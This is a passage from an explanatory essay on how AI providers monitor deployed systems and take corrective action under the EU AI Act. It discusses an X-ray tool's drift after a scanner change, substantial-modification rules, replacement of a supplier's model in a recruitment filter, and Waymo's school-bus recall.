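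Giving the old estimate the weight of even 100 missed patients is hard to defend here, because nobody had followed up that many. The provider took a rough figure of 4% and assumed that the cap on waiting time would halve it. Jackson and colleagues note that Bayesian methods can refine a risk estimate as incidents come in, but that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated starting values. The old estimate may also concern different patients, since the tool may have missed mainly small collapses before the scanner change and may miss large ones too on the new images.

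The 40 new cases also need checking. If one of the three patients would have come to harm anyway, the estimate falls to 4/140, or 2.9%. If the hospital noticed these cases mostly because patients came back ill, it may have overlooked misses that did no harm. Another 40 of those would bring the estimate to 5/180, or 2.8%. Updating also only adjusts scenarios already on the list, so following up more missed flags would not add the scenario of the missing phone calls.

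### From revised instructions to recall

The mildest response is to revise the instructions, for example by telling hospitals to read images from the new scanners first. This is quick, but it depends on busy staff following the instructions. A design change, such as retraining the tool on images from the new scanners, deals with the cause but may take months. The provider can also restrict use, for example by having the software reject images from the new scanners and mark them as unread. Radiologists would then read those images in order of arrival, as they did before the hospital bought the tool.

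The most drastic responses are withdrawal and recall, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines separately. Withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means returning, disabling or taking out of service systems that deployers already have. If the provider only withdrew the X-ray tool, the hospital with the new scanners could keep using it.

Restricting use is often the fastest way to protect people while engineers work on a better solution, so a provider doesn't have to try these responses from mildest to most drastic. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. By 20 April 2026 it had tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, while the permanent remedy was still in development, according to a recall notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.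 In another recall, over closed construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy, according to NHTSA.

Under the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 20*), a provider must take corrective action when it has reason to consider that its high-risk system doesn't conform to the Act, so it can't wait for proof. It must "immediately" bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

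Revised instructions and restrictions on use aren't on this list, but either could bring a system into conformity if it reduced the risk enough. New instructions alone probably wouldn't be enough for the X-ray tool, because nobody has tested whether hospitals would follow them and the provider can feasibly retrain it.

### The gap in Article 9(2)(d)

The cross-reference in Article 9(2) that makes it unclear whether providers must reduce risks of misuse also makes it unclear whether they must reduce risks found through monitoring. Point (c) requires providers to evaluate "other risks possibly arising" from monitoring data, but point (d) requires measures only against risks identified under point (a). On a literal reading, a provider that learned of the missing phone calls through monitoring would have to evaluate that risk but would not have to reduce it.

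The literal reading has some support. The word "other" separates the risks in point (c) from those in point (a). Article 9(5) also begins by referring to the measures in point (d), so the whole paragraph is arguably as narrow as that point.

The wider reading is stronger for three reasons. First, as with misuse, Article 9(5)(a) in the European Commission's consolidated text refers to the whole of paragraph 2. Second, the system's overall residual risk must also be acceptable, and an injury adds to that risk however the provider learned of its cause. Third, once monitoring has revealed a risk, the risk is known, so it falls under paragraph 2(a) in the next round of assessment.

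The last argument doesn't cover every case, because point (a) mentions only intended use. If monitoring reveals an unexpected kind of misuse, the duty to reduce that risk comes from Article 9(5). But a system whose overall risk has become unacceptable no longer meets Article 9(5), so the provider must also take corrective action. A provider that relied on the literal reading would therefore take a considerable legal risk. Lawmakers could have removed the doubt by changing "point (a)" to "points (a) to (c)", but the consolidated text of July 2026 still has the old wording.

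### When an update makes a new product

When a provider corrects its system, the change may invalidate the original assessment. Under the AI Act, a change after release is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, the procedure that shows that a system meets the Act's requirements, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* treats the modified system as a new AI system. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment even if only the current deployer will keep using the system.

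In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) traces the idea to older product law. Under the Commission's guide to EU product rules, a change is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment and creates a new hazard or raises the risk. Retraining the X-ray tool to restore the original 98% would probably count as maintenance. Lowering the threshold for the new scanners might not, because the extra false alarms could delay other patients. Even after a substantial modification, the guide doesn't require the provider to repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect.

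The definition covers only changes to the AI system. When the hospital replaced its scanners, the estimated harm from missed collapses rose about sixfold, although nobody had modified the tool. The scanner change does not trigger a new conformity assessment, so patients depend on the provider's monitoring and corrective action.

If every repair required a full reassessment, providers would have a reason to delay repairs. To avoid this in the United States, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If it follows the plan, it can make those changes without a new application. For the X-ray tool, a plan might allow retraining for new scanners if the retrained version flags at least 97% of collapsed lungs in a fixed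 test and raises no more false alarms than before.

The AI Act leaves room for similar plans, because a change that the provider planned in the initial assessment isn't a substantial modification. Article 43 also expressly exempts predetermined changes in systems that continue to learn after release. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* describes how this fits with medical-device law as still unclear. The FDA reviews the plan before authorising the device, but under the AI Act the vendor of a recruitment filter usually assesses its own system and could approve its own plan. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, and a broad one spares them reassessments later.

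A plan can also leave out effects on other products. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses software that rates patients' surgical risk, and a second company's alarm uses those ratings to set its sensitivity. The first company recalibrates its software under an approved plan, and the ratings become more accurate for elderly patients. The unchanged alarm now receives ratings outside the range its maker tested, and may perform worse.

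Small updates can also add up to a substantial modification. Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the regime, so that providers aren't discouraged from improving their systems, but suggests checking periodically whether the updates together amount to a substantial modification. The paper belongs to a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a light regime, although the periodic checks would limit that benefit.

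Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, draws on the philosophy of artefacts to propose that a system remains the same over time if it keeps the same function, keeps the same commitments that define when it works properly (such as accuracy and fairness), and meets them to the same degree. In Ferrario's example, the provider of an emergency department's triage system retrains it every night for a month during an outbreak and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree. By Ferrario's criterion, these clinicians are right unless the provider had planned the changes, because the new features alter the commitments.

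After the scanner change, the X-ray tool has the same function and commitments but flags a smaller share of collapsed lungs, so by Ferrario's criterion it is no longer the same system. That result fits the patients' situation better than the Act's definition does. But by the same criterion, a tool that improves from 98% to 99% also becomes a different system. As a legal trigger, the criterion would need a tolerance band, and somebody would have to decide how wide to make it.

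Whether two systems count as the same also affects which systems a field report applies to. Ferrario argues that the Act has no test of its own for deciding this when both systems are in use at the same time. If a vendor sells one recruitment filter under three names and an employer finds that one version disadvantages older applicants, an authority has to decide whether the correction must cover the other two. The provider of the X-ray tool faces a similar question when it pools cases, because the 40 follow-ups from the hospital with new scanners are weak evidence of how the tool performs at a hospital that kept its old ones.

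### When the supplier replaces the model

Suppose a company builds a recruitment filter on a general-purpose language model accessed over the internet. The supplier retires this model and offers a newer one. The filter's purpose and screens stay the same, and the new model reads CVs more accurately on average. But the filter now forwards fewer applicants educated abroad, although they are equally qualified.

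Schnurr treats a similar replacement as a borderline case that depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated it. A statement like "we may replace the model" should not be enough, since nobody can assess a model that doesn't exist yet. But the company could have planned a test for any successor, with limits on errors and on differences between groups. If the new model passes, the replacement is arguably a planned change. The new model in this case would fail the limit on group differences, so the company would have to correct the filter or treat it as a new system.

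The old field data lose much of their value as well. Three years of monitoring may have given the company a reliable estimate of how often the filter rejects good applicants, but that estimate describes the retired model. In Bayesian terms, the company should give its prior much less weight. It can recover some evidence by running both models on the same applications for a few weeks and comparing the results.

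That comparison is possible only if the supplier announces the change in time, and Schnurr finds that the Act contains little on how companies in the supply chain should notify each other of modifications. The filter's maker should therefore negotiate a contract that guarantees a fixed model version, a notice period and a period of overlap between the old and new versions. A supplier with thousands of customers may refuse, and the maker then has to rerun its own tests often enough to notice an unannounced change.

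### Waymo's recall over school buses

Waymo's recall of December 2025 shows the full cycle from field report to correction and back to field reports. The recall concerned school buses. Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. Under US road safety law, any remedy for a safety defect is a recall, so a software update counts. In the AI Act's terms, the same update would be a way of bringing the system into conformity.

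Waymo's filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), gives the cause. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature caused no known problems of this kind until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software classed some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on.

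| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Waymo's monitoring records what turns out to be the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin, Texas |
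| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Monitoring worked fairly well at first. Waymo's engineers found the behaviour while analysing a rise in the rate of such events, and every car had the fix 56 days after the first known case. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. NHTSA had started from a single incident in Georgia, but because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, it reasonably judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

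Waymo believed that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, but Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November, after the company said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. NHTSA asked the company in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), whether it had done so or planned to. Education Week (2026) reported that the district was still making the same request two months later, so Waymo had evidently not accepted this restriction.

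The January incident led to the same hazard by a different path. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes what happened. The car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a human remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. The November fix had changed how the car weighed blocking a bus against staying put, so it did not address errors by remote assistants, which would be a separate branch in a fault tree.

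Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which lends some support to Waymo's comparison with human drivers. But even if its cars do better than those drivers, Waymo could still reduce the risk, for example by having a second assistant confirm the answer before the car moves.

The Atlanta figures suggest there may have been other causes too. Education Week reports nine violations there since May 2025, and the release Waymo blamed came out only in August.

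It is harder to say whether the fix made the incidents rarer. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). However, the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks, while roughly 35 school weeks passed between the fix and the query. If the count covers that whole period, most incidents could fall after the fix even if the weekly rate had dropped by two thirds. The Austin figures suggest some improvement. The district had documented 19 incidents by late November and 23 by late January, although the winter holidays fell in between.

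Outsiders can't settle the question because the total number of incidents is confidential in NHTSA's filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. But citations are an incomplete measure, because a car gets one only if somebody records the violation and the police act on it.

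New scenarios have continued to appear in Waymo's field data. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles at the end of November 2026 because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The police-signal fault may be unrelated to the earlier school bus fault, but in both cases a stopped car set off too early. A provider that had recorded the school bus fault as "a stopped car sets off too early" would have had a reason to check other situations in which a car must wait.
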